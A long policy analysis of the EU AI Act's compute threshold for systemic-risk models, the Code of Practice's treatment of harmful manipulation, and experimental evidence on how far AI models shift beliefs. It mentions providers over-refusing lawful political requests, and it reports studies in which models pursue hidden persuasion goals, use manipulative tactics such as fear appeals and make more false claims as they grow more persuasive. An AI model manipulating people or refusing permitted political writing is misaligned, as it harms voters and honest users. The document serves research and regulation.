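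These arguments support using compute to decide which models to examine, and the Act partly works this way. Under the European Commission's guidelines, a provider that contests its classification can submit actual or forecast benchmark results showing that, despite the compute used, its model does not match the most advanced ones. The Commission will also consider how far the model exceeds 10^25. It does not accept safeguards as a reason to exempt a highly capable model, because in its view the risk remains and the provider must keep managing it.

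The compute threshold is a weaker filter when a capable model falls below it. The model's provider has no routine occasion to show the Commission its test results, as providers above the threshold do, so the Commission must find out for itself that the model is as capable as theirs.

### Where the count and the capability come apart

Developers keep finding ways to train equally good models with less compute, through better data, architectures and training methods. Erben and colleagues cite DeepSeek's models as recent examples. Suppose, for illustration, that the compute needed for a given ability falls by two thirds each year. Matching a model trained with 10^25 FLOP would then take about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP after one year and 1.1 × 10^24 after two. These equally capable successors would fall below the threshold that the original model exceeded. Erben and colleagues warn that efficiency estimates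 for the most advanced models are uncertain because experiments at the largest scale are too expensive to run.

This matters most for open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. They tend to match the best closed models after a delay, and the closed models' providers can control who uses a new ability only until then. If the open model needed less compute than the original, it may also be below 10^25 FLOP, so its provider would not have had to assess systemic risks before release. DeepSeek-V3, a large and capable open model, was trained with a third of the threshold compute. Llama 3.1 405B is also open but used far more compute than the threshold, so openness alone does not put a model outside the rules.

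Distillation widens the gap further. A developer trains a small model on the outputs of a large one, and the small model gains some of the large one's ability with much less compute. The guidelines do not count the large model's training compute towards the small one's total, so that total understates the compute behind the small model's abilities. If the large model took 5 × 10^25 FLOP and the small one 5 × 10^24, only the large one is above the threshold. There are practical reasons for excluding the large model's compute, since many developers may distil from the same model, and Erben and colleagues see no reliable way to calculate how much of its training each has inherited.

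Developers once used almost all their training compute on the first stage, in which a model learns to predict text. Reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever led to success, has since become a larger part of development. Erben and colleagues estimate that fine-tuning Llama 3.1 405B on example answers took about 1% as much compute as its main training run. For DeepSeek-R1, which DeepSeek built on V3 to reason through problems step by step, they report that later training took about 20% of the total. On that split, R1's total would be roughly 4.1 × 10^24 FLOP, still well under the threshold, yet the later training brought a disproportionate gain in reasoning. Hacker and colleagues report that several writers consider the compute test outdated because of this shift and gains in efficiency.

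Smaller models can improve a great deal too. In one study that Erben and colleagues describe, fine-tuning a model with 1.3 billion parameters on high-quality synthetic data raised its score on a standard set of mathematics problems from 45% to 68%, using about 2% as much compute as its original training. The improvement was specific to that kind of problem, and small models still lacked the flexibility of large ones across different fields. Compute therefore remains mostly sound as a measure of general ability, but the result undermines the assumption that a model far below the threshold must be weak at every dangerous task.

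The threshold excludes compute that a model uses after release. A reasoning model can produce thousands of tokens of intermediate work before it answers, and it often solves harder problems when it produces more. The forward pass for each token takes about two operations per active parameter, so working for 10,000 tokens instead of 100 takes about 100 times as much compute, but the model's training total does not change. Recital 111 limits the count to activities before deployment, so the Commission could not easily include this compute by rewriting its guidelines.

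Training compute can also overstate capability. If a developer merges five models that each took 3 × 10^24 FLOP to train, the guidelines count the merged model at 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP. Erben and colleagues point out that merging usually improves a model by much less than the added compute would suggest. The threshold would catch this merged model, which might be only slightly better than its parts, and miss a more capable distilled model.

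The Commission does not count the compute used to generate synthetic data if the data is publicly accessible, so a company close to the threshold could lower its total by publishing its data, though competitors could then use the data too. Erben and colleagues expect any fixed definition to encourage training methods that technically comply with it but avoid its purpose. This weakens the claim that compute is hard to game, because a developer that needs the computation may still be able to move it to a category that does not count.

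### Should the threshold go up or down?

Efficiency gains are a reason to lower the threshold, because the same ability now takes less compute, but the growth of the largest training runs is a reason to raise it. Using Epoch AI's data, Erben and colleagues report that training compute for notable models grew four- to fivefold a year between 2018 and 2024. Their forecast of how many models would exceed 10^25 between August 2025 and August 2026 was extremely uncertain, ranging from 25 to 2,007. Even 25 is more than one would expect from the "handful of companies" the Commission had in mind in 2024, although one company can have several models.

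Erben and colleagues recommend raising the threshold to 10^26 FLOP, a figure that some US laws already use. They argue that 10^25 covers older models that probably pose no systemic risk, and that the AI Office could not examine so many models thoroughly. They would aim to cover the 10 to 20 most advanced models and review the threshold twice a year. Llama 3.1 405B would fall below the new threshold, so the presumption would no longer apply to it, and DeepSeek-V3 would be even further below.

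Their recommendation fits the Act's relative definition and shares its weakness, since a model trained with 3 × 10^25 FLOP does not become safer when a rival trains a larger one. Erben and colleagues reply that society may adapt in the meantime, for instance by using AI to strengthen its defences, and that the Commission can still designate individual models. Defences may not improve that quickly against every harm, and compute figures do not measure whether they do.

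Raising the threshold once would also help only briefly. If the largest training runs keep growing four- to fivefold a year, they will be ten times larger in about a year and a half, and a threshold of 10^26 would then be as far behind the frontier as 10^25 is now. As one alternative, Erben and colleagues discuss setting the threshold automatically at a tenth of the largest known training run. The threshold would then keep pace with growth, but developers would find it harder to plan, and the leading companies could influence it by choosing what to disclose.

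The Commission has studied changing the threshold but has not changed it. It planned to brief EU countries in September on an update, according to MLex's *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold*. The study by Erben and colleagues then appeared among the Joint Research Centre's six reports of October 2025. The Joint Research Centre's *New JRC collection of external scientific reports* (2025) presents the reports as a basis for future work on the Act, but a note in the study states that its recommendations are not the Commission's position.

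In February 2026, LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) listed a review of the compute threshold among the Commission's priorities for the year, citing an internal note seen by MLex. Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that by April the Commission had still not committed to an update, although experts and EU governments had urged one. He wrote that tens of models were likely to pass 10^25 in the following months. Article 51(3) sets no date for changing the threshold and no number of models that would make a change necessary. The original 10^25 threshold was still in force in late July 2026, days before the Commission gained the power to enforce these rules with fines.

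The same internal note listed further work on the criteria for systemic risk among the items that could wait, so the threshold might rise before the Commission has agreed on benchmarks for the models that would lose the presumption.

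## Where does disinformation fit among the harms that count as systemic?

The provider of a model with systemic risk must work out which harms to look for. Recital 110 of the AI Act mentions disinformation among them. The Code of Practice, the EU's voluntary code for general-purpose AI, instead refers to harmful manipulation, which covers most organised disinformation but not false content spread without a purpose. A provider that signs the Code's Safety and Security chapter must always assess harmful manipulation, but it decides whether other false content is a systemic risk.

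### The wording of recital 110

The recital contains two lists. The first gives examples of systemic risks, including negative effects on democratic processes and "the dissemination of illegal, false, or discriminatory content". Kluwer Copyright Blog's *First draft of the General Purpose AI Code of Practice has been released* (2024) notes that these examples are not exhaustive. The second list sets out concerns that international work on AI had already identified, such as weapons development, hacking, and "the facilitation of disinformation" with threats to democratic values and human rights.

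Under the first list, content only has to be false, so a chatbot's factual errors could qualify. The second list requires that someone intends to deceive and that the deception threatens democracy or rights. If a shop uses AI to write fake reviews of its products, it is spreading disinformation, but the reviews would not qualify under the second list because they don't threaten democracy or rights.

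Being on either list does not by itself make a risk systemic, because the risk must also meet the binding definition in Article 3. Recital 110 adds that systemic risks increase with a model's capabilities and reach, and that misuse and poor reliability influence them. This wording is broad enough to cover both planned disinformation campaigns and innocent errors. Legislators left the details to codes of practice, which under Article 56 should help identify the type and nature of systemic risks.

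### From disinformation to harmful manipulation

The Commission appointed independent experts to write the Code, and they published three drafts before the final version. The first two appeared on 14 November and 19 December 2024, according to the European Commission's *Second Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published* (2024). Each version had a category for manipulation that signatories had to treat as a systemic risk, but its contents changed:

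| Version | Mandatory category | What it covered | Other false content |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | Persuasion and manipulation | Large-scale persuasion, manipulation, disinformation and misinformation, with risks to democratic values and human rights | Mostly inside the mandatory category |
| December 2024 | Large-scale harmful manipulation | Large-scale manipulation, such as election interference and coordinated campaigns that distort public debate | Signatories had to consider harmful content and effects on democratic processes |
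| March 2025 | Harmful manipulation | Targeted distortion of behaviour that leads people to decisions they would not otherwise take and causes significant harm on a large scale | Listed for "potential consideration" |
| July 2025 | Harmful manipulation | Strategic distortion of behaviour or beliefs, aimed at large populations or high-stakes decision-makers | Signatories must draw on it when they list possible risks, then decide whether it is systemic |

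The November draft was the closest to recital 110. It had six mandatory risks, and its examples included election interference, loss of trust in the media and the "oversimplification of knowledge", which a model could cause by giving everyone the same bland answer. One critic, Hugging Face, which hosts AI models for others to download, objected in its blog post *EU AI Act* that "remote and speculative risks" took up too much of the list. It blamed definitions from large developers, and argued that this emphasis excluded smaller organisations and was unlikely to prevent harm.

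By December the drafters had reduced the list to five risks without moving it towards everyday harms, and the manipulation category no longer mentioned disinformation or misinformation by name. MediaLaws' *AI Code of Practice 2nd draft analysis*, a legal commentary, criticised how much judgement the draft left to providers. It cited Romania, where the constitutional court had just annulled a presidential election after accusations that pro-Russian campaigns had used TikTok to influence voters. If a country's own institutions struggle to establish whether an election was manipulated, a company will not find it easy either. The commentary also objected that signatories had to "treat" some risks as systemic but only to "consider" others, including effects on democratic processes, and that the draft did not explain the difference.

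In March 2025, the *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (Oliver, Peukert, Samwald and colleagues, 2025) removed large-scale illegal discrimination from the mandatory list, which left four risks. The drafters wanted to concentrate on risks specific to high-impact capabilities, and they considered some of the dropped risks serious but better dealt with elsewhere, for instance in the EU's data protection law or the Digital Services Act. This reasoning is only partly convincing for false content, because the Digital Services Act places duties on the platforms where people see a false story but does not oblige a model's developer to examine, before release, how much easier the model makes it to produce one.

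A smaller change is consistent with this narrowing. The *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (Oliver, Peukert, Samwald and colleagues, 2024) listed the EU's Code of Practice on Disinformation, a voluntary code for online platforms, among the chairs' influences, but the corresponding passage in the third draft omits it. There was also political pressure at the time. MediaLaws noted that US Vice President JD Vance had criticised EU laws in February 2025 as too onerous for American companies, and that one of the Code's experts expected attempts to dilute the AI Act. The drafters' notes mention stakeholder comments and give legal reasons, so the timing alone is weak evidence that this pressure caused the narrowing.

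The final version partly reversed the March change. The third draft had listed false content and harm to democratic processes among the additional risks that providers "may choose to assess". In July 2025, the drafters required providers to consider such risks, which partly meets what MediaLaws had wanted, though providers still decide which of them are systemic. The final appendix has no notes like those in the March draft to explain whose comments led to the change.

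The chairs' statement on the final text, available on the non-profit Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* page, covers the scope of the duties but does not explain the choice of risks. The chairs wrote that the core of the Act's definition is a risk specific to the most advanced capabilities, and that they had drafted the chapter for only about 5 to 15 providers. They also urged the Commission to state in its enforcement priorities that the duties cover only such risks. On this view, a model that argues unusually well deserves attention, but false content in general does not, because much weaker models also produce it. This interpretation is legally sound because it follows Article 3, but a harm named in the recital may go unexamined if a provider concludes that it is not systemic.

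### How Appendix 1 sorts risks

The final text, *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues), sets out in Appendix 1 two routes by which signatories should identify systemic risks. In the first, they compile their own list from five types of risk taken from the Act's definition: risks to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole. The examples they must draw on include risks to democratic processes, risks to freedom of expression and information, and risks from "illegal, violent, hateful, radicalising, or false content". They must also take into account past incidents, near misses and relevant information from the AI Office or the Scientific Panel, which could include an AI Office warning about false voting information.

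The provider then analyses each risk on the list. Three characteristics are essential, and they restate the three elements of the Act's definition. Six others are contributing characteristics, which inform the decision. The risk may:

- grow with the model's capabilities
- grow with its reach
- materialise faster than people can respond
- set off further risks
- be hard or impossible to reverse
- allow a few people or events to cause disproportionate harm

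A covert campaign in the last days before an election could have all six characteristics. A small team could run it, fact-checkers might not have time to answer it, and officials cannot easily repeat a vote. The characteristic about reach had no equivalent in the third draft. It helps the case that false content from a very popular model deserves attention, but it cannot replace the essential requirement that the risk be specific to high-impact capabilities.

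Appendix 1 also lists possible sources of systemic risk. It names 14 capabilities, including the ability "to manipulate, persuade, or deceive", and 10 propensities, such as a tendency to invent facts or produce misinformation. Another 13 items cover affordances, meaning what a model's setup and surroundings allow it to do, and other circumstances. They include the model's access to tools, its number of users and how easily someone could remove its safeguards. The final Code therefore lists misinformation as a possible cause of systemic risk, whereas in November 2024 it was part of a mandatory category.

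The second route consists of four specified systemic risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or accidents; loss of control over a model; large-scale cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. A signatory must include all four, whatever it concludes about the essential characteristics. Once free models write equally persuasive lies, disinformation might stop being specific to advanced models. A provider could then argue that it had nothing to assess under the Act's definition alone, but a signatory would still have to examine harmful manipulation.

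Samwald and colleagues set out the same further steps for a risk identified by either route. The provider develops scenarios of how the harm could come about, analyses the risk and decides whether it is acceptable. Article 55 of the Act also requires providers that have not signed to assess systemic risks, but they work from the Act's definition, without a fixed list of four risks.

### What counts as harmful manipulation

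The Code defines the risk as one of "enabling the strategic distortion of human behaviour or beliefs". The word "enabling" means it is enough that the model could help someone else cause the harm, even if the provider does not intend it.

"Strategic" is the most important limit. The Code's glossary doesn't define it, but in ordinary usage it implies a plan or a goal, so it would cover a government trying to keep voters at home but not a model getting a date wrong. It is less clear whether the goal must belong to a person. The third draft explicitly included the propensity of models to manipulate. The final definition omits this, but the Code's list of risk sources still includes a tendency "to manipulate or deceive". A model that misled people in pursuit of its own objective would therefore probably count.

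"Distortion" must mean more than change, because any good argument changes beliefs. The Code does not specify when a change becomes a distortion. The final text is wider in one respect than the March draft, which covered only behaviour and required that people make a decision they would not otherwise have made. A campaign that convinces millions of people that officials have rigged an election now qualifies even if those people all vote as they had planned.

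The distortion must work "by targeting large populations or high-stakes decision-makers". No number defines a large population. A single victim can be enough if that person makes high-stakes decisions, for example a central bank governor deceived by months of messages from an invented adviser. A romance scam against one pensioner does not count, even if it uses the same techniques.

Harmful manipulation can work through "persuasion, deception, or personalised targeting", and any one of these is sufficient. It can therefore use only true statements, such as accurate crime reports that an operator selects for each reader to make them afraid. The category thus includes some content that isn't disinformation, and it excludes much disinformation that is too small in scale to qualify.

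The definition also includes models that "significantly" improve someone's ability to persuade or deceive, particularly in long conversations and where people cannot reasonably detect the influence. The word "particularly" means these features add weight but are not required, so an open campaign could still qualify. The definition does not specify the baseline for "significantly", which could be a human writer, an older model or the best free alternative. A later section covers how providers test for this and set tiers.

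### Five cases

Suppose an operator uses a frontier model to run 50,000 fake accounts that argue with voters before an election. This is nearly a textbook case of harmful manipulation. The operator has a goal, the audience is large, and readers do not know they are talking to software, which is deceptive even if every post is accurate. The main doubt is whether the model significantly improves the operator's abilities, which it does not if an older model would do the job just as well.

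A chatbot that mistakenly gives voters the wrong polling date is different because nobody is trying to distort anything, however many people read the answer. The provider must consider this risk under the heading of false content, but may well find that it lacks an essential characteristic. Weaker models also make such mistakes, often more frequently, so the provider could conclude that the risk is not specific to high-impact capabilities. The best counterargument is that people check a capable model's answers less often.

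The third case is a single viral deepfake (a realistic fake recording of a real person) in which a candidate appears to admit taking bribes. Its maker has a strategy and may deceive a large population. But the Code concerns what a model makes possible, and one recording shows little about that, especially if older tools could have produced it. The deepfake is better seen as evidence, which a provider should use when developing scenarios for harmful manipulation if its new model makes such recordings cheap and hard to detect.

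A model that flatters millions of users is harder to classify. Developers can cause this by accident when they train a model on user ratings, because people tend to rate agreement highly. Users may become surer of false beliefs, but without a strategy behind it, this doesn't count as harmful manipulation as the term is ordinarily read. It then falls under the provider's own list of risks, where public mental health is one of the examples. If the company discovers the effect and keeps it to hold users' attention, there is a strategy, although its aim is commercial and the change in beliefs is a side effect. A regulator could reasonably decide that case either way.

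Finally, a provider might secretly adjust its own model to favour one party. This fits the wording of harmful manipulation well, since it is a deliberate attempt to influence a large population by deception. It fits the Act's general definition of systemic risk less well, because a mediocre model with enough users could do the same damage. A signatory cannot use that argument to leave the risk out, however, because harmful manipulation is on the mandatory list. In practice, the company responsible for finding the risk would also be causing it, so the AI Office would depend on outside evaluators, employees or users to notice.

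As these cases show, the treatment of disinformation depends heavily on its purpose. False content without a strategy is left to the provider's own list of risks, and the provider may properly end its analysis there if it finds no systemic risk. Signatories report their assessments to the AI Office, so the decision can be challenged, but the provider makes the initial judgement.

### The ban on manipulation and the duty to label

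Two other parts of the AI Act deal with deceptive content, and both apply to AI systems and their uses, regardless of how much compute was used to train the underlying model. Article 5, whose prohibitions have applied since February 2025, bans systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques if these materially distort people's behaviour by appreciably weakening their ability to make an informed decision. For the ban to apply, people must also take a decision they would not otherwise have taken, in a way that causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm.

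Those conditions make the ban hard to apply to political campaigns. A regulator would have to link a system to changed decisions and then argue that voting differently, or not voting, amounts to significant harm. The Code requires a provider to consider such a campaign while it is only a possibility, and no court has to find that anyone was deceived. The Code is also milder, because it requires the provider to manage the risk, whereas Article 5 prohibits the practice.

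Guidance in the third draft, from March, treated the risk of harmful manipulation as present unless a provider could rule out, without reasonable doubt, that its model would enable a system to use the techniques covered by Article 5. Almost any fluent language model can write deceptive text, so few models would have passed. The drafters removed this guidance from the final version, along with the conditions about changed decisions and significant harm. A provider now has more freedom to judge how serious the risk is, but must consider a wider range of effects.

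Article 50, which has applied since August 2026, sets disclosure rules. Providers of systems that generate text, images, audio or video must mark the output so that software can detect it as artificial. Organisations that publish deepfakes, or AI-generated text that informs the public on matters of public interest, must disclose that the content is artificial. The text is exempt if a person has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility for it. People must also be told when they are talking to an AI system, unless this is obvious.

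Article 50's labelling duties don't depend on whether the content is true, so an accurate AI-written news report may need a label while a false story by a human author does not. Labels help readers judge material from people who follow the rules, but the operator of a covert network has every reason to remove them. Article 50 also does not bind someone who makes a deepfake for purely personal, non-professional use. Labelling therefore does little about the campaigns that the Code's definition is mainly concerned with.

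### Does the trigger endanger free expression?

One objection to regulating disinformation at the level of the model is that it could restrict lawful speech. Most false statements are legal in Europe, and so is trying to change people's minds. A provider that must reduce the risk of manipulation may find it simplest to make its model refuse political requests. A charity with honest arguments could then no longer use the model to help write a referendum leaflet. The refusals would also affect other companies' products built on the model, and the charity would have no official decision to challenge in court.

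Defenders of the rules can reply that the provider's duty is to assess its model and reduce unacceptable risks. Under these rules, nobody has to delete a post, no speaker faces a penalty, and officials do not draw up a list of forbidden claims. Samwald and colleagues also include freedom of expression and information among the examples that providers must draw on when they look for risks, so providers have reason to examine excessive refusals too.

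This addresses the fear of direct censorship but not the fear of indirect restriction, because safeguards affect what people can write. The effect depends largely on which safeguards a provider chooses, and the definition allows safeguards based on either conduct or content. A provider can look for customers who operate thousands of fake accounts and act on their conduct without judging their opinions. If it instead blocks persuasive writing about migration, it restricts honest campaigners along with manipulators.

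Under the November 2024 wording, providers would have had to treat large-scale misinformation as a systemic risk, and so would often have had to decide what was true. The narrower final category reduces that problem, a benefit that critics of the change should take into account. But it also covers persuasion and beliefs without requiring any falsehood, and "distortion" remains undefined. MediaLaws worried that providers might use their discretion to do too little, but it also allows them to restrict too much. The AI Office could check for this by asking providers how often their safeguards block lawful political requests and considering the answer alongside the results of their manipulation tests.

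## How far can AI systems change what people believe?

In controlled experiments, advanced models are good at changing people's minds, a precondition for harmful manipulation to be a danger. A text conversation of about ten minutes with a leading model moves average opinion on a policy by roughly 9 to 13 points on a scale from 0 to 100, although most of the effect fades within months. Larger models tend to be more persuasive, but a developer's training methods and a user's instructions can matter more than size. A law that selects models mainly by training compute may therefore miss some persuasive ones.

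### The basic experiment

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports a study of 76,977 adults in the UK, who chatted with one of 19 models about one of 707 political issues. Before and after the chat, participants rated their agreement with statements about the issue from 0 to 100. The researchers told the model which position to argue for, then compared the participants' final ratings with those of a control group that had no persuasive conversation.

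The conversations shifted opinion by 9.4 points on average, and a March 2025 version of OpenAI's GPT-4o shifted it by 11.8. Some participants instead read a 200-word message written by a model. Talking to GPT-4o was 41% more persuasive than reading its message, and for the larger GPT-4.5 the difference was 52%. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) had found no clear advantage for interactive messages in two American studies, but those were much smaller. Hackenburg and colleagues found that 36% to 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained after a month.

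Many people hold their views on housing or transport policy loosely, but they may be more attached to a candidate. In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned people to talk with a model that argued for one of the top two candidates in the 2024 American presidential election, the 2025 Canadian federal election or the 2025 Polish presidential election. They report larger effects on candidate preference than are typical of traditional video adverts. The conversations lasted three to five rounds, and about a third of the effect remained more than a month later. Adverts are easy to outperform, however, because one political advert usually changes little and demands less attention than a conversation.

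### AI against expert persuaders

Campaigns can already pay people to argue with voters, so comparing AI with skilled humans is more useful. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) arranged 18,978 text conversations with 6,923 people. Each participant talked to either a human or an AI model, without being told which. In three of the four experiments, the persuaders argued for one of ten positions on UK policy. The control group chatted with an AI model about a non-political topic.

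The researchers gave the experts strong incentives, including a top prize of £1,000. They also let the debaters vote on which positions everyone would argue for.

| Persuader | Preparation | Average shift in opinion (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 132 ordinary members of the public | None | 4.7 |
| 19 professional canvassers | Received the issues a week ahead | 6.9 |
| 87 top performers from a persuasion tournament | About 13 practice conversations | 7.2 |
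| 56 elite debaters, including four world champions | About 8 hours of paid research | 8.3 |
| 43 of the same debaters, after coaching | A further 8 hours with a tool built around the AI that had beaten them | 9.7 |
| AI models, including GPT-4o, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 | An instruction to persuade with information | About 13 |

The coaching tool showed debaters how much each of their earlier conversations had changed the other person's mind, and what the AI would have written in their place. They then used more facts, but their gain in persuasiveness was too small to distinguish from chance. None of the 275 people who acted as persuaders in the first two experiments had an estimated effect above the AI average.

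An average shift of 13 points could mean that everyone moved a little or that a few people moved a lot, so Hackenburg and colleagues also counted how many people changed sides. Of those who at first opposed the position, 48% supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to a human, depending on the group of persuaders.

The AI's lead came mostly from how much it could write. It replied almost instantly with an average of 294 words, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. When researchers limited the AI to about the debaters' length and speed in one experiment, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. The limit also cut the number of checkable claims in a conversation from about 37 to 12. Across the groups of humans and versions of the AI, those that made more claims changed more minds.

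This makes the result harder to use as an argument for regulating only the most advanced models, since many older and cheaper models also write much faster than people do. The comparison may slightly overstate AI's advantage, because the researchers disabled copying and pasting to keep AI-written text out of the human replies. Real campaign workers can paste prepared answers, which would reduce the difference in speed.

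### What makes a model more persuasive?

In their 2025 experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues varied the models, their training and their instructions to find out what makes AI persuasive. Much of this work concerned post-training, the stage after a model has learned to predict text, when developers shape how it responds. They tried two methods meant to increase persuasiveness. In the first, they fine-tuned models to imitate about 9,000 of the most persuasive earlier conversations. In the second, they trained a separate "reward model" to predict how much a reply would change someone's mind. The chatbot then generated at least 12 possible replies at each turn, and the reward model selected one.

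| Change | Extra shift in opinion (points) |
|---|---|
| Ten times as much training compute | 1.6 |
| March 2025 version of GPT-4o instead of the August 2024 version | 3.5 |
| Reward model chooses the replies of open Llama models | 2.3 |
| Reward model chooses the replies of commercial models | 0.6 |
| Fine-tuning Llama models on persuasive conversations | 0.3, within the range of chance |
| Instruction to use facts and evidence, instead of simply to be persuasive | 2.3 |
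| Information about the participant | 0.4 |

Instructing the AI to use facts and evidence made it more persuasive than seven alternative instructions, which included telling stories, appealing to the participant's moral values and asking about their views before arguing. Conversations under this instruction also contained the most checkable claims. Each additional claim was associated with about 0.3 points of extra persuasion, and differences in the number of claims accounted for 44% of the variation in persuasiveness across all conditions. The researchers randomly assigned the instructions but not the number of claims, so the claims may not have caused all of the extra persuasion.

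Personalisation had a surprisingly small effect, given how often people worry about it. Some versions gave the model the participant's age, gender, education, party, ideology and explanation of their opinion, but no method of using this information added more than a point. Argyle and colleagues likewise found that tailored messages were not clearly more persuasive than a generic one.

Earlier evidence suggested that personalisation makes messages more persuasive. Matz, Teeny and colleagues (2024) found in *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale* that people rated AI-written messages as more persuasive when they matched their political ideology, and were willing to give slightly more money to politicians who used them. But people can call a message persuasive without changing their minds, so the later experiments are a better guide to changes in belief. On this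 evidence, the personalised targeting that the Code of Practice mentions adds little to ordinary persuasion.

### How much comes from scale?

The effect of scale is the finding most relevant to a compute threshold. A tenfold increase in a model's training compute adds 1.6 points to its persuasive effect, so doubling the compute adds only about half a point. If the largest training runs keep growing four- to fivefold a year, as Erben and colleagues reported for 2018 to 2024, scale alone would add about one point a year. A user can add more than twice that by telling a model to rely on facts and evidence.

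The largest model in the 2025 experiments had about 64,000 times the estimated training compute of the smallest, and the same trend implies a gap in persuasiveness of more than seven points between them. A very small model is therefore a poor substitute for a leading one. Near the AI Act's threshold, however, the trend predicts that a model trained with 10^24 FLOP will be only 1.6 points less persuasive than one trained with 10^25.

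Hackenburg and colleagues found no reliable link between size and persuasiveness among models that companies had post-trained themselves. xAI's Grok-3 had about twelve times the estimated training compute of GPT-4o but shifted opinion by 9.1 points, compared with 11.8 for the March 2025 version of GPT-4o. Scale could still matter at the frontier, because differences in post-training may have hidden its effect. The researchers also had only a few such models, relied on outside estimates of their compute and could not see how the companies had trained them.

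The two versions of GPT-4o are the best evidence that post-training matters, since they are thought to be the same size. The newer one was 3.5 points more persuasive, about as much as the trend predicts from a hundredfold increase in compute. OpenAI had not described the changes in enough detail for the researchers to identify the cause. A developer could therefore make a model much more persuasive in an ordinary update that barely adds to its total compute.

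The 2026 experiments used much newer models and found an average effect of about 13 points. GPT-4o's effect a year earlier was 11.8 points, but the two figures are not directly comparable because the 2026 experiments covered different issues and used only the information-based instruction. Still, there is no sign of a sudden jump in persuasiveness. Hackenburg and colleagues had raised the possibility that human psychology limits how far anyone can be persuaded, however capable the persuader.

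### A small model with expert help

Llama 3.1 8B is an open model with eight billion parameters, small enough to run on a good laptop. Its training took about 7.5 × 10^23 FLOP, roughly a thirteenth of the AI Act's threshold. It shifted opinion by about 6 points by itself and by about 9 when the reward model chose its replies. With the reward model, it was at least as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o, which was trained with an estimated 50 times as much compute.

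From this, Hackenburg and colleagues conclude that people with limited computing resources could build highly persuasive systems and avoid the safeguards on commercial models. The experiment only partly supports this, because in the system that matched GPT-4o, a small model wrote possible replies but the reward model that picked the best one was a fine-tuned version of GPT-4o. When the researchers fine-tuned the Llama models themselves on persuasive conversations, they found no clear improvement.

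Getting training data is another obstacle. Researchers trained the reward model on 56,283 conversations in which they had measured people's opinions, and few small groups could afford to collect that many. In the later study, Hackenburg and colleagues published only 24 example conversations. The UK AI Security Institute, the government body that funded the work, does not share the rest because the transcripts often contain personal data and others could use them to train persuasive models. But a state could collect its own data, and a company that runs a popular chatbot might use its users' conversations.

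An open model could perhaps do the choosing in place of GPT-4o, in which case the operator would not need a commercial model, but the researchers did not test this. The choosing happens while the system is in use, so it would not add to the small model's training compute. Even with GPT-4o's help, Llama was almost three points less persuasive than the best version of GPT-4o. A small open model can therefore come close to the best models with help, but these experiments do not show that it can match them without it.

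### More facts, more false claims

Hackenburg and colleagues also checked whether the models' claims were true. They used an AI model with web search to rate 466,769 claims, and its ratings agreed closely with those of professional fact-checkers on a sample. Overall, 81% of the claims were accurate. The proportion fell in several of the conditions that made models more persuasive:

- When the researchers told the March 2025 version of GPT-4o to use facts and evidence, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions.
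- The share of accurate claims was about 13 percentage points lower for that version than for the less persuasive one from August 2024.
- The reward model lowered the share by about 2 points for the Llama models.

Hackenburg and colleagues then estimated the effect of combining the most persuasive choices of model, training and instructions. Such a system shifted opinion by 15.9 points, or 26.5 among people who initially disagreed. It made about 22 checkable claims per conversation, of which 30%, or six or seven, were inaccurate, compared with about one in the average condition.

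The false claims seem to be a by-product, since they did not make the models more persuasive. When the researchers told a large Llama model to make things up, it made slightly more inaccurate claims but was no more persuasive. A model asked for a lot of evidence apparently runs out of true facts that support the argument. This blurs the line between disinformation and misinformation, because a campaign manager who asks only for strong evidence, without meaning to deceive anyone, can still send voters thousands of false statements.

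The models in Lin and colleagues' experiments also made inaccurate claims. In all three countries, models that argued for right-wing candidates made more of them, according to a press summary from Nature Asia (2025). In a commentary quoted in that summary, Chiara Vargiu and Alessandro Nai write that this can happen even when a model is told to be truthful.

People are unlikely to catch the errors. In the 2026 experiments, people who heard a larger share of false claims were hardly more likely to think that their partner had lied or made things up, and accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally persuasive. Some models were more accurate on average than the human persuaders, while others were far less accurate. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that much ordinary political advocacy is also selective or misleading, so whether AI leaves voters worse informed depends on what it replaces.

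### Testing for manipulation

Most of these experiments measured persuasion, which may be honest. The AI laboratory Google DeepMind tried to measure manipulation, which *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) defines as influence that deliberately bypasses or weakens a person's ability to reason. The study tested one model, Gemini 3 Pro, on 10,101 people in the UK, the US and India. Some participants considered a public policy, others divided an imaginary sum of money between two investment funds, and the rest chose between two invented health supplements.

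Each participant gave an initial preference and then joined one of three groups. The first group read cards that mostly favoured one option. The other two chatted with the model for at least five turns. In one of these, the researchers gave the model a hidden goal but told it not to invent information or deceive. In the other, they told it to use manipulative tactics, such as appeals to fear or guilt. Participants then stated their final preference and could act on it, for example by signing a petition or giving up part of their pay.

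The published counts can be turned into people per hundred:

| Outcome | After reading cards | After a chat with a hidden goal | After a chat with manipulative tactics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switched sides on a policy | 31 | 46 | 49 |
| Agreed to sign a petition | 34 | 39 | 40 |
| Donated to a policy group | 12 | 15 | 15 |
| Switched preferred investment fund | 35 | 62 | 65 |
| Invested their bonus | 52 | 60 | 62 |
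| Switched preferred supplement | 46 | 41 | 55 |

The figures for switching include only people whose first preference was the opposite of the one the cards or the model favoured. On policy, about 14 more people in every hundred changed sides after chatting with a model that had a hidden goal than after reading the cards. The cards were also one-sided, so this difference is the additional effect of the conversation. The effect might have been larger in a comparison with people who had read nothing. The differences in donations were small enough to be due to chance.

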